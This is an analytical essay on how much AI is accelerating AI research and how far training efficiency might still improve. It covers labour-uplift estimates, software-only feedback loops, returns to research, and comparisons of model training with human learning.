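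Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the published result, which suggests that agents still have difficulty implementing an idea even when they know roughly what it is.

This is one test with one target, which is demanding because a published technique is a success picked from many projects, most of which produced nothing as good. Owen and Bye also say that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. Still, other researchers reached a similar conclusion with a different method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* and its accompanying article, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished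 conference papers, and those papers' authors graded the results.

All of this is consistent with METR's main finding. METR estimated how fast one company improves its models with people and AI working together, while InnovationEval tested what AI can do without people. OpenAI's data mostly cover how much researchers use agents and for which tasks. Agents can save researchers a lot of time on code and broken experiments even if they don't have good research ideas. METR also reports that AI can't yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training by itself, though some Anthropic researchers described "signs of life".

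### What a doubling implies for researchers

The conflict is sharper if one asks how much AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the speedup must be far more than twofold.

Her calculation splits the growth of effective compute into its two parts. Let c be the normal yearly growth in training compute and a the normal yearly growth in compute multipliers, both in orders of magnitude. Suppose overall progress doubles while training compute grows no faster than before. The multipliers then have to grow x times as fast, where

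c + xa = 2(c + a), so x = 2 + c/a

If training compute grows fivefold a year, c is 0.70. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year, a is 0.48 and x is about 3.5. If they normally improve tenfold, a is 1 and x is 2.7. Cotra's own assumptions put x at 2.5 to 3. She widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The next step is from compute multipliers to labour. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute count equally:

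speed of algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

If experiment compute follows its previous trend, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress takes 2² = 4 times as much effective labour, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times as much.

The same steps give very different results across METR's range of estimates. The table assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration and that training compute grows fivefold a year.

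| Speed-up in overall progress | Labour uplift if algorithms normally improve 3 times a year | Labour uplift if they normally improve 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 3.9 times | 2.8 times |
| 1.9 times | 10 times | 6.4 times |
| 2.9 times | 32 times | 18 times |

The assumption of equal weights matters just as much. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour, Cotra's range of 4 to 9 becomes 3.5 to 7.4. With a weight of one third, which is close to Ho and Whitfill's estimate of staff's share of OpenAI's research spending, it becomes 8 to 27. If researchers are a poor substitute for compute, even unlimited extra labour may not be enough.

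Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new speed. Suppose algorithms normally improve threefold a year and have been improving twice as fast for six months. They are then ahead of the old trend by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. If r, the returns to research effort, is 1, holding the new speed takes 1.7 times as much research input as at the start. If only labour can increase, it has to triple, so the original fourfold uplift has to become twelvefold.

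Cotra guesses that the uplift is now about tenfold, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold when they use internal models. A tenfold uplift means that each researcher does ten days of work in one day, including meetings and thinking. This is different from having a team of ten, because people working in parallel duplicate and wait for each other's work.

Other estimates are much lower, though most are older. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely that spring.

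Kwa (2026) argued in July that the uplift at Anthropic from coding agents alone was above 2, because staff were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. For example, if research output depends on code with a weight of one third and on everything else with a weight of two thirds, 8 times as much code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much output. The argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. As a reason for caution, METR's *Notes* report that early in 2026, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

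A tenfold uplift is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's data. If researchers still spend a tenth of the time a project took before AI, the speed-up can't exceed 10 times, even if AI does everything else instantly. OpenAI's researchers still do nearly all the high-level planning and often have to correct agents on longer tasks, which together probably take more than a tenth of the original time.

Anthropic's agents may be better, and its researchers may have found ways to need less planning per experiment. But it seems at least as likely that part of the acceleration came from something else. The obvious candidate is extra compute for experiments, because Cotra's calculation assumes there wasn't any.

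Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

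### The argument for a software-only feedback loop

So far, people and AI have done the research together, and the numbers of chips and staff have both kept growing. The most dramatic forecasts assume that AI does all the research. With better algorithms, the same chips could then run more or better AI researchers, which would find still better algorithms, so progress could speed up without new hardware.

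Whether it would depends on r. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles. The laboratory can now run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. It therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. With r at 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first takes three months, the second takes about two, and the whole series would in theory finish in about ten months. In practice it would run into some physical limit first. With r at 1, every doubling takes three months. With r at 0.5, the doublings take 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and progress fades.

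This simple version ignores the compute used for experiments. If labour and experiments count equally and the supply of chips is fixed, the condition becomes r > 2, which is higher than the central estimates for language models. But better algorithms could also reduce the compute each experiment needs, if a laboratory can learn as much from a small, efficient model as it once did from a large one. In that case both inputs grow and the condition returns to r > 1. The AI researchers would become more capable as well as more numerous, which makes the condition easier to meet.

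METR's report gives some support to people who expect a fast feedback loop. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. However, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. One year of faster progress, with people still directing the work and compute still growing, is also weak evidence about what r would be without people and with fixed compute.

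### Do scale-dependent gains weaken the argument?

Training compute would hardly grow during a software-only feedback loop, so improvements that depend on scale would bring smaller gains than they have in the past. Estimates of r based on past progress may therefore be too high.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) of Forethought accepts this objection but thinks its effect is small. The size of the error depends on how long compute grows between the discovery of an improvement and the measurement of its gain. In an invented example, a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense one in small runs and 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. Someone who measures the gain only after years of scaling will credit the researchers with the full factor of 4.

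Davidson guesses that laboratories instead compare each new recipe with a fairly recent one. In another invented example, a laboratory trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026:

1. The 2025 recipe would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. The measured gain is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3 times.
2. To remove the effect of scale, the laboratory trains a smaller model with the 2026 recipe and only 10^25 FLOP.
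3. The 2025 recipe would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model. The gain at constant compute is 2.5 times.

Old improvements don't distort this comparison. Both recipes use the transformer, for example, so its growing advantage over older networks cancels out. Only improvements made during the year can inflate the result, and only by as much as they benefit from one year's growth in compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and the laboratory measures its progress every three months, compute grows only 1.5-fold between measurements, so the distortion is smaller.

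This is a good reason not to apply the transformer's whole historical effect to today's estimates. But even a small correction can matter when r is close to 1. On a logarithmic scale, a gain of 2.5 is 24% smaller than a gain of 3.3, so an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

The published estimates of r also don't use the kind of measurement Davidson describes. Ho and Whitfill's figure for OpenAI uses a rate of threefold a year, which comes from data over a much longer period and may include more of the scale effect. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the efficiency of their new recipes at last year's compute as well as this year's. The cost would be modest because the smaller runs need only last year's compute.

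### Faster engineering, similar models

Lambert accepts much of the evidence for acceleration but doubts that it leads to superintelligence. He expects AI to become better than any person at programming large clusters of chips within a few years, which would make experiments far easier to run. He doesn't expect this to make the models "dramatically different in nature".

Lambert's reason is that AI improves fastest at things a program can measure. Much of the work of training and running models can be measured this way, for example by the tokens a chip processes each second or the cost of an answer, so agents can try thousands of changes and keep those that help. Companies have already been cutting 10 to 30% from the cost of serving a model after its launch. Lambert thinks agents could bring this software close to the limits of the chips within a few years, after which the gains from this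 source would mostly end.

There is no comparable measure of how well agents choose a research direction, and they did badly on the two closest tests. METR's finding also covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far it extends to broader abilities. If the acceleration is mostly in mathematics, coding and similar work, Lambert and METR could both be right.

Lambert thinks it is reasonable to expect AI to automate pretraining research within two to three years, at least the choice of architecture and data for models like today's. That would cover most of the changes that have produced efficiency gains so far. The compute needed for a given ability could then fall faster than it does now, even if the best models gained few new kinds of ability.

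## How many further orders of magnitude could remain?

Training efficiency could probably improve at least another hundredfold (two orders of magnitude), but nobody has a reliable estimate of the limit. The best evidence for further gains is that people learn with less computation than the largest language models use, and with far less text. The methods researchers have tested so far would close only part of that gap.

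### Computation over a human lifetime

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several kinds of estimate. He gives most weight to estimates of the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what it can do. These suggest that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second would be enough.

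Another method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, such as the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence that the first range isn't much too low. The brain's energy use also suggests an upper bound, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is needed.

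A billion seconds is about 32 years, so by that age a person has used the equivalent of

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of its 2026 models, and the general trend points to about 10^27 for the largest current runs. The table shows the gap, in orders of magnitude, between runs of these sizes and human learning.

| Brain's computing power (FLOP per second) | Total over 10^9 seconds | Gap to a run of 10^26 FLOP | Gap to a run of 10^27 FLOP |
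|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 FLOP | 4 | 5 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 3 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 1 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 FLOP | none (the brain uses 10,000 times more) | none (1,000 times more) |

The central estimate of the gap is 2 or 3 orders of magnitude, but anything from 0 to 5 is plausible. The gap grows whenever a laboratory trains a larger model, even though the larger model is more capable. It therefore measures the room for improvement only if the model is about as capable as a person.

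### The much larger gap in data

Suppose a person hears and reads 30,000 words a day. Over a billion seconds (about 32 years), that is about 350 million words, or 460 million tokens at three quarters of a word per token. Someone who read for seven hours every day might reach 1.5 billion tokens. Large models train on well over 10 trillion tokens. The comparison below assumes a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 30 trillion tokens.

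| | Person aged 32 | Training run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4.6 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^13 | The run uses 65,000 times more |
| FLOP per token | 2.2 × 10^15 | 3.3 × 10^12 | The person uses 650 times more |
| Total FLOP | 10^24 | 10^26 | The run uses 100 times more |

The gap in data between language models and people is nearly 5 orders of magnitude, compared with 2 for compute. The two gaps overlap, so multiplying them would be a mistake. People seem to need little text partly because the brain does so much computation for every word, although much of that computation is for seeing, moving and other tasks.

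Language models can't yet make the same exchange. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large network would have a loss of about 3.2 after one pass over 460 million tokens, compared with about 2.0 for Chinchilla itself. Repeating the text would help, but with ordinary methods the benefit soon runs out.

### How fair is the comparison?

The calculation leaves out evolution, which shaped the structure of a newborn's brain and its ways of learning over hundreds of millions of years. Pretraining arguably replaces evolution as well as childhood learning, but the human genome is too small to store much knowledge of the world. It has about 3 billion base pairs, or roughly 750 megabytes, and most of it has little to do with the brain. That is still enough to store a good network design and good learning rules, which are what researchers are trying to find. Evolution's role is therefore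 a reason to think that these may be very hard to find, but not that they don't exist.

People also learn from their senses. If the eyes send the brain about 10^7 bits per second, a person receives around 10^16 bits in a billion seconds, about ten times as many as 30 trillion tokens of text contain. But people who are blind from birth still learn to speak and reason, so visual data can't explain most of the difference.

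A stronger objection is that language models learn far more than any person does. A single model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about law, medicine and programming. A model that had to know only what one person knows might need much less training, in which case the comparison overstates the possible gain. It is also unclear which model to compare with a person, because current models outperform most people at mathematics and programming but did badly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method.

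There could also be more room for improvement than the comparison suggests, because the brain's efficiency isn't an upper limit. Carlsmith estimates how much computing power is probably sufficient, not the minimum, and he notes that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's. But he also warns that the right software may be very hard to create.

### An estimate of the limits of software

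Davidson and Houlden of Forethought estimated in 2025 that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI system able to automate AI research. This range includes both the gains needed to match the efficiency of human learning and further gains beyond it.

How much of the total comes from matching human learning depends on how much compute the first such system takes to train. If it takes 10^28 FLOP, matching human learning at 10^24 FLOP would be a gain of 4 orders of magnitude, leaving 2 to 12 for gains beyond the brain. If it takes 10^26 FLOP, matching human learning would be a gain of 2 orders of magnitude, leaving 4 to 14. In both cases, most of the upper estimate comes from gains beyond the brain.

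That is also the weakest part of the estimate. Davidson asked various people how learning could become more efficient than the brain's and had them guess how large the gains would be, then had others review the answers. One reviewer thought there could be further fundamental improvements, and Davidson included them so that the range wouldn't be too conservative. He later agreed with a critic that the real uncertainty is much wider than the estimate's range.

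Some gains beyond the brain's learning efficiency seem likely, because a person can't copy what someone else has learned and most people spend much of their time on things that teach them little. But no existing system learns more efficiently than people across a wide range of tasks, so no measurement can show whether such gains would add up to 2 orders of magnitude or 12. The range is best read as a sign that well-informed people don't expect software efficiency gains to run out soon.

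### Learning more from the same text

Experiments on small models directly show some of the remaining room for improvement. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text, about half of what the person in the example above takes in.

With the usual methods, repeating the text and enlarging the network eventually made the models worse because they overfitted, learning details of the training text that don't carry over to new text. The team fixed this with stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. The best setting was about 30 times the usual one. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. By extrapolating to ever larger models and averaging ever more of them, they estimated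 that this approach could match the baseline with 5.17 times less data. Distillation preserved 83% of the benefit of averaging in a single model an eighth of the size.

A fivefold gain is 0.7 orders of magnitude, while the gap between models and people is nearly 5. Yu and Xiong (2026) achieved gains of a similar size by rewriting existing text. If the two methods combined perfectly, the total gain would be about 25-fold, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. But their gains may overlap, because both methods help a model get more out of the same facts.

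These methods use more compute to need less text, so they are not compute-equivalent gains while fresh text is plentiful. They become valuable once a lab can't find enough good text for its next run. They also move language models a little closer to people, who do much more computation per word.

### Getting more from the chips

Halving the number of bits used to store each number roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. Most of the arithmetic in DeepSeek-V3's training already used 8-bit numbers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that a number can't have less than 1 bit. Going from 8 bits to 1 takes three halvings, so it could speed up training at most 8-fold, and models would probably learn much less effectively before reaching 1 bit.

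Utilisation is limited too, since a laboratory that already uses 40% of its chips' peak speed can gain at most a factor of 2.5. Together, lower precision and perfect utilisation would bring a 20-fold gain, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. The same post guesses that this kind of engineering might speed up a hasty first implementation about 20-fold, but only about 3-fold once engineers have made the easy changes.

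None of this reduces the number of operations, so outside estimates may already count it as better hardware, for example when a laboratory buys chips that handle lower precision.

### Sparser models

Mixture-of-experts models reduce the number of operations by using only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them per token. A dense model with a trillion parameters would use about 31 times as much compute per token and should perform at least as well after training on the same text, so the gain from sparsity at this size can't be more than about 31-fold.

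One scaling law predicts a gain of about 7 times for models this sparse, at a smaller compute budget. A better design could then add at most a factor of 31/7 ≈ 4.4, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, without changing the numbers of parameters. A developer can raise this limit by adding experts, but a larger model needs more memory and more communication between chips, which a FLOP count does not measure.

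### Better use of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is probably where today's methods waste the most. When a program marks an answer as right or wrong, the model gets at most one bit of information from the whole attempt. If the model is right a quarter of the time, the average is

−0.25·log2(0.25) − 0.75·log2(0.75) ≈ 0.81 bits

When reinforcement learning grades only the final answer of a 10,000-token attempt as right or wrong, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits of feedback per token. In pretraining, it gets feedback on every token. A method that could identify which steps led to a wrong answer would extract much more information from the same attempts. But this doesn't tell us how many orders of magnitude of efficiency remain, because many of the extra bits might teach the model nothing useful.

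There is some evidence of room for improvement outside pretraining. Ivanov found that the abilities of open reasoning models kept rising when pretraining loss stayed the same, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

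Forethought cautions that reinforcement learning probably works better on larger pretrained models. If so, some of the remaining efficiency gains in reinforcement learning will become possible only as pretraining improves.

### Extrapolating the loss

Pachocki bases his outlook on OpenAI's loss curve. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki extrapolates from recent progress and expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki says he doesn't know what these will be and that current tests may not cover them. According to Lorica, he also thinks many advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

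OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. At the rate of 0.156 a year that Cotra and Denain found since February 2026, the time needed to reach a loss of 0.70 is

(0.732 − 0.70) / 0.156 ≈ 0.2 years

At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the older rate of 0.022 a year, it would reach 0.70 in about a year and a half and 0.68 in almost two and a half years. If gw is right that the steep fall came from using up a backlog, the actual times will probably fall between these estimates.

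All of this assumes that 0.68 is above the irreducible loss, or floor, of OpenAI's test code. The floor is unknown outside the company. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki lists the unknown floor as one of four problems with using loss to set limits. The table uses the scaling law L = E + kC^(−g), with g = 0.18, to estimate how much more effective compute OpenAI would need, starting from a loss of 0.732.

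| Assumed floor | To reach 0.70 | To reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.8 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.60 | 4.7 times | 16 times |
| 0.67 | 56 times | 25,000 times |
| 0.69 | 2,900 times | impossible |

The value of g comes from web text and is probably too high for OpenAI's code. A lower value would raise every number in the table. Ordinary progress could bring OpenAI to 0.68 within a year or so if the floor is low, but even several more orders of magnitude in effective compute might not be enough if the floor is just below 0.68.

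The floor limits how far the loss can fall, but it doesn't limit efficiency in the same way. Even if no model could ever get below 0.69, researchers could keep finding ways to reach 0.70 with less compute. The floor also doesn't limit ability, since o3 was much more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same loss.

It is also hard to know what a given fall in loss would bring. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore better evidence that he expects OpenAI's pretraining to keep improving than evidence that any particular ability will appear in that range.

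### Reasons to expect less

Laboratories can't repeat the largest past gains, which came from replacing LSTMs with transformers and correcting the balance between parameters and training text.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a long-running disagreement about how much efficiency remains to be gained. Some people think machine-learning researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow, unless they switch to a completely different approach. Others think there are a huge number of possible improvements, which add up to orders of magnitude but take thousands of person-years to find. The post leans towards the first view, citing the modest gains in learning algorithms since the transformer, though its author has no experience of training language models.

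This argument is more about how progress happens than about how much room for improvement remains. The same author expects a future approach to reach human-level ability with very little compute, which implies enormous room. But laboratories would get there through a rare breakthrough, not by adding up small gains, and nobody can forecast such a breakthrough from the average rate of past progress. The modest gains also exclude better data and reinforcement learning, which have contributed a lot since 2018.

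Future gains may also need larger training runs. Forethought describes a scenario in which each level of compute makes available new improvements that were useless or undetectable at smaller scales. In that scenario, if compute stopped growing, researchers would use up the available improvements and progress would slow.

But there could also be more room than past progress suggests, because nobody knows which algorithms will become useful with more compute. Forethought gives the example of a jump from 10^27 to 10^32 FLOP, which might make many new algorithms useful. That jump would take about 7 years if compute grew fivefold a year, or nearly 13 if it grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent pace for sales of AI computing power.

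Research effort could limit further gains before the room for improvement runs out. If each doubling of cumulative research brings r doublings of efficiency, a gain of n orders of magnitude requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 10^(n/r).

| Returns to research (r) | Research needed for 2 orders of magnitude | Research needed for 6 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 times | 10^12 times |
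| 1 | 100 times | 1 million times |
| 2 | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Laboratories could plausibly do 100 times as much research as the field has done so far if their budgets keep growing. They could do a million times as much only if AI does nearly all of it. The gains at the lower end of Davidson and Houlden's range might therefore be possible in principle but out of reach for a very long time.

### Years per order of magnitude

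At a threefold yearly gain, one order of magnitude takes about 2.1 years, so 2 orders take 4.2.

The table uses three rates of efficiency gain. The lowest is the 1.57 times a year that Patel and Han measured for models and data together at small scale. The middle is the long-standing estimate for pretraining, and the highest is Anson Ho's best guess for all of training. For the remaining gains, 2 orders of magnitude is the central estimate of the compute gap between a run of 10^26 FLOP and human learning, and 6 and 16 are the ends of Davidson and Houlden's range.

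| Yearly gain in efficiency | 1 order of magnitude | 2 orders | 6 orders | 16 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | 5.1 years | 10 years | 31 years | 82 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 13 years | 34 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years | 6 years | 16 years |

The columns for 6 and 16 orders of magnitude start from the first AI system that can automate AI research, not from today. By then the pace could be very different from any of the three rates.

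Constant rates also require research input to keep growing fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. If r is 1 and research input stops growing, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount every year. If efficiency still triples in the first year, it reaches 10 times its starting level after 4.5 years and 100 times after almost 50 years, compared with 2.1 and 4.2 years if it tripled every year.
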